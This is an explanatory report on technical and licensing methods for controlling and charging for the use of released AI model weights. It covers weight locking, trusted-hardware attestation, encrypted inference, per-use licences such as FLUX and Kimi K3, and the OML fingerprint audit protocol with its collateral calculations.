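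The improvement comes from withholding part of the model, so a user without the key has incomplete weights. A user with the key has the full set and can copy it, so an owner could sell the key once at a flat price but couldn't use it to count queries. Wang and colleagues assume that trusted hardware protects the keys. They tested image classifiers and older language models such as BERT, so their figures don't show how withholding weights would affect a current text-generating model. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the missing numbers exactly, because any values that make the model useful again would be enough.

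*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) aims to make fine-tuning harder while still letting anyone run and inspect the model. The method replaces parts of the model with deeper networks that have about as many parameters and give nearly the same outputs. In tests on Qwen3 and on models trained for the purpose, the locked versions kept their abilities and ran almost as fast as the originals. Fine-tuning them took more memory and time, and training became unstable at standard settings. The lock hinders everyone who wants to adapt the model, including those with harmless purposes, and makes it no harder to use the model as released without paying.

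Locking is still a small field. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of methods for image models, found locking much less developed than methods for proving who owns a model. None of the locks described here lets an owner distribute a complete set of readable weights and still require permission for each query.

### Obfuscation as programmers practise it

Ordinary obfuscation takes much less computation than cryptographic obfuscation. Programmers add false branches, encrypt data until the program needs it, or translate the code into instructions for a virtual machine they invented. They can also disguise a model's architecture by adding layers and connections that don't change its answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes similar techniques and notes that disguising the architecture can slow a model down considerably,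 while protecting the parameters may require special hardware.

An attacker can study the files or watch the program while it runs. Obfuscation makes the files harder to study, but the processor still has to multiply by the model's weights, or some equivalent of them, during a run. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break any such protection eventually. They rate its security as low and its overhead as negligible, although they also say the overhead grows with the degree of obfuscation. Delaying attackers might still be useful for a model that will be out of date in a few months, as it is for a new video game.

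### Encrypted weights in trusted hardware

Trusted hardware makes the simple wrapper effective. The owner encrypts the weights and combines them with a program that checks tokens. When a user starts this program, the processor loads it into an isolated area of memory and issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact code. The owner sends the decryption key only if that code matches the approved version, so a user who has deleted the token check doesn't get the key. A user who runs the approved code can't read the isolated memory, even as the machine's administrator. The program can also count queries or stop after a certain number.

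For large models this requires trusted graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the calculation. The technique, known in the industry as confidential computing, became possible on GPUs in 2023, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Cheng and colleagues wrote that only ordinary processors offered it commercially and that cloud companies were still working with Nvidia to provide it on its H100 chips, but that is now out of date. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a project with the company Tinfoil to send encrypted language models to outside data centres and run them on GPUs there.

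In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing weights in this way. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key. The machine's processor, and its GPU if the owner requires one, return attestations tied to that challenge and to the running program. The broker checks the signatures, whether the certificates have been revoked and whether the evidence is fresh. If everything meets the owner's conditions, the broker encrypts the key so that only that running program can use it. The owner can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

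OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because, as Pogorelec points out, it runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the protocol's logic works, but a company would have to test the hardware protection on its own machines.

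The standard also can't detect when an attacker has physically extracted a chip's signing key, because false attestations signed with that key look exactly like real ones. Researchers have carried out physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE cites their work without claiming to have solved the problem. This is a particular concern for licensing, because the machine may be in the building of a customer the owner doesn't fully trust.

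As Pogorelec describes it, the standard controls where and when a customer can decrypt a model but doesn't count queries. An owner that wants to charge by the query would have to put a counter into the program that the hardware attests to. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said the standard "protects the model from the customer", which is close to the opposite of distributing readable weights.

*LLA* (2025) builds the licence into the chip. The owner rearranges some of the model's internal values according to a secret key, and only an accelerator that contains the key puts them back in order. The model performs badly on any other chip. Like the dongles that do part of a program's work, this design ties the customer to a particular device. Owning the chip serves as the licence, so the design doesn't by itself charge for each query.

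### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, a machine could add the encrypted forms of 3 and 5 to get an encrypted 8. In the version for OML, the user sends a query to the owner's platform, which encrypts it. The user's machine runs the encrypted model on the encrypted query, and the platform decrypts the answer. Since the platform takes part in every query, it can count and charge for each one. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, and the user never has the weights in readable form.

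Cheng and colleagues rate the extra computation that encryption requires as very high and consider current methods too inefficient for practical use with large models. If encryption made the work 1,000 times slower, for example, an answer that usually takes two seconds would take about 33 minutes. The encryption also hides only the parameters, not the architecture, and converting the model's numbers into a form suitable for encryption can make its answers less accurate. The user also has to show the platform the text of the query, which removes a major reason for running a model locally. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the platform could do the encryption inside trusted hardware to protect the user's data, but the owner and user would then depend on a chip maker after all.

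### What the user keeps under each design

Cheng and colleagues compare the designs by four properties that ordinary open weights have. A model is transparent if users can see its original architecture and parameters, local if they can keep and run it on their own machines, modifiable if they can change it, and private if they have full control of their data.

| Design | Transparent | Local | Modifiable | Private |
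| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obfuscation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fingerprints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not if the owner charges for use |
| Trusted hardware | No | Yes or no | Yes | No |
| Computing on encrypted weights | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Melange (a mixture) | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

Some of these entries are debatable. The table lists trusted hardware as not private, but elsewhere in the paper Cheng and colleagues say it protects user data perfectly. Whether it is private depends on what the program running inside the hardware sends to the owner. The table also lists encrypted models as modifiable, but users can't see the weights and can fine-tune them only in ways the owner's program supports, and the OML definition requires the owner's approval for local changes.

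Fingerprinting is the only method listed that leaves the weights readable. It doesn't stop anyone from running the model, so the owner has to rely on an agreement with the user to get paid.

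## Licences that charge by use and how use is reported

Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, already charges per image for the use of weights that customers can read and change. A customer buys a licence, runs one of the company's FLUX models on its own machines and reports how many images it makes. Other owners let most people use their weights freely and require an agreement or a visible credit only from large companies. Like Epic's royalty, both approaches depend heavily on what customers report about themselves.

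### Metering FLUX

People can use the FLUX dev weights under a non-commercial licence, so a company that pays is mostly buying permission to use them commercially. According to Black Forest Labs' *Technical Implementation & Usage* (2025), the customer's software sends a message to a metering address on the lab's server after generating an image, and the server replies within 10 to 50 milliseconds. The address identifies the model, and the message contains the customer's key and the number of images. In the sample code, the message includes neither the prompt nor the image. Customers can also report many images at once. At the end of the month, the lab invoices them for any images beyond the monthly allowance.

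Customers may rewrite the sample code as long as their reports stay accurate. Black Forest Labs could hardly stop them, and some honest customers need to do it. For example, a firm that keeps its image servers off the internet could count the images there and report the total from another machine. Black Forest Labs' *Frontier models* advertises self-hosting with "no external calls", which is true of generating the images, but reporting them requires an external call.

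A lost connection can make the count wrong. The sample message has no serial number, so if the server's reply never arrives, the software can't determine whether the server recorded the images. Sending the message again might count them twice, and the customer can't subtract the extra ones because the sample allows only positive numbers. A careful customer would keep its own log, which an auditor could also compare with the reports.

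In September 2025 the licence cost $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and $0.01 for each further one, according to Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025). A customer that makes more than 100,000 images therefore owes:

monthly bill = $999 + $0.01 × (images − 100,000)

A customer that makes 250,000 images owes $2,499 ($999 plus $1,500), or about one cent per image, while one that makes 20,000 images owes $999, or about five cents per image.

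If the first customer reports only 150,000 images, it pays $1,499 and saves $1,000. If it reports none, it still pays the $999 base fee, which is due at the start of the month. That fee covers 40% of the correct bill without any metering. At a million images, the correct bill is $9,999 and the base fee covers only 10% of it. Black Forest Labs asks customers above that volume to contact its sales team, so those with the most to gain from under-reporting probably negotiate their own contracts.

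Those prices may have changed since. In November 2026, Black Forest Labs' *Frontier models you can customize* listed four plans. Builder allows 10,000 images a month, Platform and Professional allow 100,000, and Enterprise customers negotiate their own volume. The first three plans limit the customer to ten licensed users. Builder and Platform cover one internet domain, and Professional covers three. Professional is for agencies that make images for clients, and it costs extra for each client after the third. Black Forest Labs can look at a customer's public websites, but the numbers of users, clients and images are mostly in the customer's own records.

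### What FLUX customers agree to

Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), revised in August 2026, require the customer to report data such as the number of images generated. They also let the company require the customer to install software that tracks and reports use. Customers outside the EU had the same duties under the company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025). Tracking software might reduce careless mistakes, but a dishonest customer could bypass it.

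When the licence ends, the customer must stop using the model and delete it, along with every modified copy, from all their systems. Black Forest Labs can also tell a paying customer to delete a model at any time, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Only the customer can delete the weights, though, and the company can't see whether a copy remains on a backup disk.

Customers may build FLUX into their own apps and websites but may not resell the model or offer other companies API access to it. Without this rule, customers could pool their use under one licence. Ten firms that each make 20,000 images a month would owe $9,990 in total under separate licences at the 2025 rate. If one of them served the other nine, it would owe $1,999 for all 200,000 images.

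The terms also require customers either to filter for unlawful or infringing content or to review images before distributing them. The eight sections on self-hosting don't give Black Forest Labs the right to send an auditor, which Epic's agreement gives Epic, but those sections are only part of a broader set of developer terms. Whether such terms bind someone who merely has the weights is a separate legal question.

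### Terms that apply only to large companies

The best-known size threshold is in Meta's Llama licences. A Hacker News user replying to satvikpendem recalled that the licence sets a limit of 700 million monthly active users and requires licensees to display "Built with Llama". TechTarget's *A legal minefield* notes that it also forbids using Llama to train competing models. Very few companies have 700 million users, so the threshold affects hardly anyone except Meta's largest rivals.

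Moonshot set a lower threshold in its licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, reproduces the clause in its entry *moonshot-ai-modified-mit-2025*. A product with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2", but the clause doesn't require payment. The rest is the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use.

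Moonshot's July 2026 terms for Kimi K3 went further, adding a clause about "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell others access to a running model. The clause, quoted in Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), requires such a business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months. K2's display clause used the same figure but applied it to a single product's monthly revenue.

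Several other developers have adopted similar clauses:

| Model | Who the clause covers | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, under Meta's own licences | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Get a separate licence from Meta |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts in groups with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
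| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosts and AI assistant businesses with over $50 million in annual revenue | Sign an agreement with Alibaba |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts in groups with over $10 billion in revenue in 12 months | Pass a security review by Z.ai |

Forkast, a news site, describes the Qwen threshold as a way to earn royalties from widespread use. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model but allowed commercial use of M3 below a $20 million revenue threshold, 虎嗅网 reported. According to Willison, the French company Mistral's licence for Devstral 2 gives no rights to companies whose worldwide monthly revenue exceeds a set amount.

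K3's revenue test is based on a host's total revenue, regardless of how much comes from K3. In an example from 虎嗅网, a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, needs no agreement, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue may need one as soon as it offers K3 to its first customer. Using total revenue makes the threshold easier to check, because a listed company publishes that figure but rarely says how much it earned from one model.

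Moonshot AI's K3 licence also has a display clause like K2's. Neither clause applies to internal users, who don't make the model, its output or its abilities available to anyone else, or to anyone who gets K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner". A bank whose staff use K3 for their own work therefore owes nothing and doesn't have to display the name. If the bank uses K3 to answer customers on a help page, the use is no longer internal. The bank still doesn't need a hosting agreement, because it isn't selling access to the model, but it might have to display "Kimi K3" if the service is large enough. It could avoid this by getting K3 through a certified partner, which gives large app makers a reason to choose hosts that have signed with Moonshot.

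Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wrote a clause for GLM-5.3 that affects far fewer companies and doesn't mention payment. The Italian technology firm noze read the licence file and explains in *GLM-5.3* how the licence defines a hosting business. To count as one, a business must let others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over their inputs, the parameters or the training data. The definition excludes products that use the model for particular features, and companies that only pass requests to another host. The firm concludes that for a European company of ordinary size, the licence works like the MIT licence.

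For the few companies with revenue above $10 billion, the risk is the review itself. The clause, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the review's scope and method. Brand and Lambert also point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", while the corresponding Chinese term has a meaning in Chinese law. A large group might not know which subsidiaries' revenue to include.

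### Why owners single out hosts

Most small users would be expensive for an owner to find and would pay little if charged. Hosts are easier to find because they advertise the models they sell. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven hosts selling K3 through OpenRouter, a service that directs queries to many providers.

K3's size also helps Moonshot. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take 20 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Analysts cited in *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, expect few customers to run a model this large themselves. Most will have to buy access from a host. By contrast, thousands of firms can run a small image model on their own machines, which may be why Black Forest Labs charges its users directly.

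Reports differ on how many hosts K3's threshold covers. Interconnected, a blog about technology and China, calls $20 million "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, which it calls China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Both can be right, because revenue from the cloud platforms' other businesses counts toward the threshold, while an independent host may sell little besides tokens. Either way, the clause covers the American cloud companies from which Moonshot hopes to earn the most.

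### Sharing a host's revenue

A host that crosses K3's threshold must negotiate, but the licence doesn't set a price. 腾讯科技 explains that the 30% Moonshot wants from Microsoft, Amazon and Google is an opening position. Moonshot has already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, according to The Jerusalem Post. In July 2026 Chinasoft International, a Chinese provider of computer services, announced that it would share token revenue from Kimi models with Moonshot, but didn't give the percentages.

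The parties also have to agree on what counts as revenue. Suppose a host sells the million queries from the earlier example, with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output each. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and most hosts charge the same. At those prices, the host collects $10,500:

- If Moonshot gets 30% of everything the customer pays, it receives $3,150.
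- If the host may first subtract, say, $7,000 for processors and network connections, Moonshot gets 30% of the remaining $3,500, or $1,050.

The investor Guo Tao, quoted in China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026), called this choice a central issue in the bargaining. He thought 30% was high for the industry and more likely to be Moonshot's upper limit than the final figure.

Both calculations start from the host's token count. If the host reported only 600,000 of the million queries, a 30% share of gross revenue would come to $1,890, and Moonshot would lose $1,260. A host could also reduce the payment without lying about the count. Cloud companies also sell storage, databases and security, so one could discount K3 to attract customers and earn its profit on those services. An owner could guard against this by setting a minimum payment per token.

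Resellers also complicate the count. 腾讯科技 points out that some companies that offer K3 only pass queries to a host. If both reported the same queries, Moonshot might charge for them twice. Collecting fees only from whoever runs the weights would be simpler. Together AI, Modal and DigitalOcean run the model on processors they provide, and DigitalOcean checked its version against Moonshot's benchmarks before offering it. Such checks might help an owner learn which hosts run its model and whether they run it properly, but they don't measure sales.

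A hosting contract can also pass conditions on to the host's customers. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers from using them or their output to build competing AI systems, and from removing attribution notices. It can suspend an account if it reasonably suspects a breach.

Moonshot's talks with the American companies may still fail for reasons unrelated to how use is counted. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and American officials accuse it of stealing from an Anthropic model to help create K3. The Jerusalem Post reports that Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from copying another model's answers. A blacklist could prevent a host from paying Moonshot its share even if both sides agreed on how to calculate it.

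### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A contract with a host settled the Cursor dispute, which began with a missing credit. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a display clause like K2's, and Willison filed the release under "janky-licenses". On 19 March, Cursor launched Composer 2, charging $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. In its launch post, Cursor attributed the model's improvement to further training but did not mention Kimi.

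After an outsider found Kimi's name in Cursor's traffic, users pressed the company for an explanation. They complained that Cursor had misled customers about the model's origin and that it might have broken Moonshot's licence, which required products above the size threshold to display Kimi's name. Only the second complaint concerned the licence, and settling it required knowing what agreements Cursor had.

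Cursor admitted the omission from its launch post, and co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss". Moonshot then said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership, as eWeek reported on 23 March. An owner can grant a customer different rights from those in its public licence, so Moonshot's statement largely answered the accusation that Cursor had used the model without permission, though it didn't excuse the omission.

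The traffic had correctly revealed the base model, but outsiders couldn't see the contract that authorised its use. Anyone looking for unlicensed models will have the same problem, because a private agreement may permit a missing credit or explain an unexpected match. An owner that works through several hosts would need to know which customers each host has authorised before accusing a customer of a breach. Four months later, Moonshot wrote the exemption for certified partners into K3's public licence, so outsiders at least know that such arrangements exist.

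### How licence terms get lost

Cursor worked with a host that had an agreement with the model's owner. Many other developers take a model from Hugging Face, modify it and publish the result, which someone else then builds into an application. The original licence terms can be lost at any of these steps.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. They describe systemic non-compliance, with developers dropping restrictive clauses and publishing under permissive terms in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application.

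The 35.5% can't be read as the share of applications that owe fees, because an application's licence may cover only its own code, with the model still under its original terms, and many restrictive clauses forbid certain uses rather than require payment. But a company that reads only the application's licence may never learn that a restriction exists. The researchers also built a program that checks almost 200 kinds of licence clause, and it could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications. This suggests that many conflicts are routine enough for software to handle.

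Terms also change when developers build new models from existing ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found 162 types of licence. The researchers compared models with the ones they descended from and looked for an order in which licences change. The order they found fits 84% of the changes and runs mostly from restrictive and commercial licences to permissive ones or to copyleft ones, which require modified versions to stay under the same terms. Seven of the first eight licences in the order are restrictive, including those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The 84% covers only models whose licence changed, so it doesn't show how often developers change a licence.

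The licence listed for a model can be wrong. OpenMDW (2026) found that Hugging Face's description of OpenSeek-Small, a Chinese research model, has at times named a different licence from the one in the model's own files. Nvidia's page for Kimi K3 lists a "Modified MIT License" (Nvidia, 2026), although Moonshot released K3 under its own licence, which includes the clause about large hosts. Someone who relied on that label might expect the K2 terms and overlook the need for an agreement.

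*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that owners also lack tools for checking whether users follow the terms. It studied RAIL licences, which permit general use but forbid certain purposes. These licences covered 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, and open-source licences covered 61.5%. Different RAIL licences often word the same prohibition differently, which makes it harder to write one program that checks them all.

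Licence terms that get lost when a model is redistributed probably matter less to Moonshot than to Black Forest Labs. Moonshot needs at most a few dozen hosting companies to read its licence, and a cloud company's lawyers are likely to check the original. Black Forest Labs sells to small firms, which may find a fine-tuned FLUX model with the wrong licence label and never learn that commercial use costs money. None of these studies measures how many firms use a model without paying, so the lost revenue is unknown.

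### Competition from free models

An owner's price also depends on what other developers give away. Brand and Lambert observe that in 2026 the American developers Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, while the leading Chinese developers added restrictions. Meta's new open models therefore no longer have a threshold like Llama's.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has written OpenMDW, a permissive licence specifically for models. Version 1.1 came out in May 2026. TechTarget explains that a single file grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights in whatever the developer publishes, including the weights. Users must keep the attribution, but they don't have to pay a fee or share their changes. They lose their rights if they join a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright.

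By August 2026, OpenMDW had counted 48 model releases under its licence from 12 publishers. Nvidia made 30 of those releases. The releases cover many kinds of model, from robotics to weather forecasting. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over a standard licence such as Apache 2.0. The choice hardly matters to an owner that wants to charge for a model, because both licences let competitors offer it for free.

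Not all models have permissive terms. Stephen O'Grady of the research firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, and TechTarget reports that 40 of them weren't closed. He classed 20 of those as "open weights" and the other 20 as "weights available", a category for models that may carry restrictions on use.

Free models limit what the owner of a similar model can charge. In the earlier example, the host collected $10,500 for a million queries to K3 and paid Moonshot up to $3,150. If a free model costs as much to run, the host could sell it for $7,350 and keep the same amount. To choose K3, a customer would have to value it at least $3,150 more. Large cloud companies offer many models side by side, so customers can compare them on their own tasks and switch without moving their data. Moonshot can charge more while K3 is clearly better, but the next free release may end that advantage.

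Some owners avoid this problem by giving away the weights and charging for their own service. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro but raised its peak API price by 350%, according to 虎嗅网. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, but use still grew by 400%, presumably because demand for AI was growing quickly. Zhipu also released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT. Alibaba released a small Qwen3.8 model under Apache 2.0 but restricted the largest one, and Black Forest Labs offers one of its smaller FLUX models under Apache 2.0.

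Developers earn substantial revenue by charging per token for models run on their own servers. Licences aimed at other companies that host the models have so far led mainly to negotiations. As of late August 2026, 虎嗅网 found no significant income from these licences in the developers' published accounts.

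## Permission tokens, collateral and audits

Moonshot and Black Forest Labs depend on counts that their customers supply. OML 1.0 adds a way to check such counts from outside, by combining audits with a deposit that a dishonest host can lose.

### From the licence to the penalty

Besides the owner and the host, the protocol needs a platform that keeps the records and provers who pose as ordinary users. In their white paper, Cheng and colleagues describe it with Sentient's own platform in that role:

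1. The host signs a licence and deposits collateral.
2. The platform trains a set of fingerprints into a fresh copy of the model, records which host will receive it and sends it out. Each host's copy has its own set.
3. When a customer sends a query, the host forwards it to the platform with the fee. The platform enters the query in a log and returns a signed permission token.
4. The host runs the model and sends the customer the answer.
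5. From time to time, a prover sends the host a fingerprint query and passes the answer to the platform.
6. The platform looks for that query in its log. If the query is missing and the answer matches the fingerprint, the host loses some or all of its collateral.

The model works just as well if the host skips step 3, because the weights contain no check. The token is only a receipt showing that the host reported the query, which protects an honest host against a false accusation.

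In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a typical fingerprint consists of the opening words of an ordinary paragraph and an unrelated English word as the response. Suppose a prover sends a few words about a lighthouse, and the expected response is "walnut". The platform can reach three conclusions:

| Is the query in the log? | Answer | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Any | The host reported the query and keeps its collateral |
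| No | "Walnut" | The host used its copy without reporting it and loses collateral |
| No | Anything else | The platform has no proof and takes no action |

In the last row, the platform can't tell whether the host answered with a different model, which isn't a breach, or ran the licensed model but altered it enough to spoil the fingerprint.

Waiting for a token before every answer would slow the service, so the white paper lets hosts request tokens in batches within a set time. The platform then has to keep each probe secret until the deadline has passed, because a host that learned of it earlier could still report the query and avoid the penalty. The log needs only a hash of each query, since the platform knows the fingerprint queries and can hash them too, although what the hashes reveal about customers is a separate problem.

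### How often an audit succeeds

Suppose a host reports a share a of its queries, chosen at random, and hides the rest. A single probe falls among the reported queries with probability a. The host escapes only if every probe does, so for n independent probes that all work:

chance of escape = a × a × … × a = a^n

A host that reports 95% of its queries has a 95% chance of passing one probe, a 60% chance of passing all of ten and a 0.6% chance of passing all of 100.

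In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model has 1,024 fingerprints and its host reports 98.6% of queries. The formula puts the host's chance of escaping detection at 0.986^1,024, or about 5 in 10 million, which agrees with their statement that the audit fails less than once in a million times. The main text defines α as the share of queries that the host hides, so with n fingerprints the chance of escape is (1 − α)^n. The appendix redefines α as the share that the host reports, which should make the chance of escape α^n, but it prints 1 − α^n, the chance that the audit succeeds.

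The formula doesn't include the number of queries the host serves, so a hundred probes are as likely to expose a host that hides 5% of a billion queries as one that hides 5% of ten million. Each probe costs the prover only the ordinary price of a query.

The supply of fingerprints limits probing much more than money does. Cheng and colleagues assume that the host learns a fingerprint once the platform has checked it, and can then block the query or train the response out of the model. Each fingerprint therefore works only once, so the 1,024 in their example allow about ten probes a week over a two-year licence.

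The formula also assumes that the host hides queries at random, which a careful cheat wouldn't do. Suppose a host gets 95% of its queries from a public chatbot and 5% from one large corporate customer. It could report all of the chatbot's queries and none of the customer's. Every probe would arrive through the chatbot and appear in the log, so the host would never be caught, however many fingerprints the platform used.

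### Probes that don't work

Some fingerprints stop working after the host modifies the model. For example, 712 of 1,024 survived ordinary fine-tuning in one of Cheng and colleagues' tests. Their formula doesn't allow for this, but a simple extension does. If a probe works with probability s, it exposes the host only when the host has hidden the query and the fingerprint also works. The probability of both is (1 − a)s, so:

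chance of escape = (1 − (1 − a)s)^n

A host that hides 5% of queries escapes detection by 100 probes 0.6% of the time if every fingerprint works, 8% if half of them work, and 78% if only one in 20 does.

These figures assume that fingerprints fail independently, but a host might find one filter that blocks them all. If it has a 50% chance of finding one, an average probe still works half the time, but the chance of escape is just over 50% instead of 8%. An owner therefore needs to know whether fingerprints tend to fail together, as well as how many fail on average.

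By the same reasoning, a platform can use an audit to estimate roughly what a host owes. If all fingerprints work and five of 100 probes are missing from the log, the best estimate is that the host hid 5% of its queries, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. If only half of the fingerprints work, the same count suggests 10%. The platform would have to finish all 100 probes before confronting the host, whereas Cheng and colleagues' protocol stops as soon as it proves one violation.

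### How much collateral is enough

Cheng and colleagues don't calculate how much collateral a host should deposit. The amount depends on what the host could save by cheating and how likely it is to escape. Suppose a host should pay $100,000 a year for ten million queries, at one cent each. By hiding 5% of them, it saves $5,000. If it keeps that money even when an audit succeeds, cheating doesn't pay on average as long as

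collateral ≥ savings ÷ (1 − chance of escape)

For the host in the example, with 100 probes, this gives:

| Share of fingerprints that work (s) | Chance of escape | Collateral needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6% | $5,030 |
| 0.5 | 8% | $5,430 |
| 0.05 | 78% | $22,600 |
| 0 | 100% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the host never loses its collateral, so it doesn't matter whether it deposited $5,000 or $5 million. A larger deposit can make up for fingerprints that often fail, as long as they sometimes work.

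The collateral amounts in the table would deter a host from hiding 5% of its queries, but not from hiding all of them. With s at 0.05, a host that reports nothing will almost certainly lose its $22,600 but saves $100,000 over the year. The platform could demand collateral slightly above the full annual bill. It could also spread the probes over the year and end the licence at the first violation, which limits how much a host can save.

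With 100 probes a year, $1,000 in fees comes due between probes. If one fingerprint in 20 works (s = 1/20), a host that hides everything will be caught after 20 probes on average, having saved $20,000. A host that hides 5% will be caught after 400 probes on average, or four years. It saves only $50 between probes, so its total is also $20,000. Under this arrangement, the collateral has to cover the fees due between two probes, divided by s, however much the host hides.

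This works only if a violation ends the free use, but the owner can't recall the weights. The host could close its service, forfeit the $20,000 collateral and reopen under another name with the same model. It would in effect have paid $20,000 to keep a model that costs $100,000 a year. A lawsuit or a damaged reputation might make this less attractive, but the calculation doesn't include either.

Collateral also costs honest hosts money. At an interest rate of 8%, tying up $22,600 costs about $1,800 a year. A large cloud company would hardly notice, but a small host might choose a free model instead.

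### Dishonest provers

The basic protocol relies on a single trusted prover, who knows both the queries and the expected responses. Cheng and colleagues also consider a group of provers who may lie for or against the host.

A prover can collude with the host by revealing the fingerprint queries in advance, so that the host reports those and hides others, or by changing the answer before sending it to the platform. The white paper gives provers part of the collateral they cause a host to lose, but the host can offer a larger bribe because it stands to lose the whole amount. To counter this, Cheng and colleagues give each prover different fingerprints and assume that at least one prover is honest. Suppose the platform divides 1,000 fingerprints equally among ten provers and the host bribes nine. A host that hides 5% of its queries then has only a 0.6% chance of escaping detection by the honest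 prover, who has 100 fingerprints. If the honest prover has only ten, the chance rises to 60%.

A prover who wants to harm the host could report an answer without sending the query. The platform would find no token in its log and might punish a host that did nothing wrong. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues give provers the queries but not the expected responses, so a prover has to get the right answer from a copy of the model or guess it.

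The scheme's safety depends on how hard the responses are to guess. If each response is one of 10,000 equally likely words, a prover who guesses once for each of 100 fingerprints has about a 1% chance of getting at least one right. If the prover can narrow each response down to 50 words, the chance is 87%. The reward gives provers a reason to guess, so the platform would probably need to penalise wrong claims.

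The platform could also require several matches before it takes any collateral. In Cheng and colleagues' description of the protocol, one match without a token is proof of a violation, but Cheng's 2025 slides require "a sufficient number" of matches to identify a model. Requiring three matches instead of one would protect honest hosts better, but it would also help dishonest ones. With 100 working probes, a host that hides 5% of its queries would escape 12% of the time instead of 0.6%.

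A match proves only that someone ran the host's copy, even if nobody could have guessed the answer. A prover who obtained those weights could run the fingerprint query on their own machine, get the right answer and accuse the host. To rule this out, the platform would need evidence that the answer came from the host's service, such as a signed response or a recording by an independent witness.

### Trust in the platform

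The platform creates the fingerprints, keeps the log and decides who loses collateral, so a dishonest platform could do more damage than a dishonest prover. For example, it could query a model it has never marked, record the response and later claim that the pair was a fingerprint. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues suggest linking queries to responses with a cryptographic rule that nobody can change after release. They cite Chain & Hash, a fingerprinting method that does this with hash functions.

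They also propose splitting the platform's work among several independent operators. In one experiment, they trained four copies of a model with 256 fingerprints each and merged them into one. All 1,024 fingerprints still worked when the queries were natural text. When the queries were random strings of tokens, 93% worked with one merging method and 72% with another. This suggests that no single operator needs to know every fingerprint, although someone still has to merge the copies and deliver the result.

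The white paper similarly divides the issuing of tokens among several operators. Each contributes part of a signature, and the system works as long as most of them are honest. They publish the signed requests on a blockchain, where a host can find its token if an operator fails to send it. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, holds the collateral and deducts the penalty.

A blockchain makes it hard for the platform to delete a token or keep a deposit for no reason. But a smart contract can't observe what a chatbot told a prover. It has to rely on an outside report, so the parties still have to trust whoever supplies and checks it.

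### Use that provers can't reach

A prover can test only a service that accepts its queries. The white paper by Cheng and colleagues therefore claims to trace only use through public APIs, and suggests this approach for owners who will tolerate some untracked local use. If a bank ran the model only for its own staff, the owner would still have to check the bank's records, as software vendors do.

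Some public services are also hard to probe, because the protocol assumes that the host passes the model's answer directly to the customer. If a lender uses a model to read loan applications and tells applicants only "approved" or "declined", a prover can't see whether the model answered "walnut".

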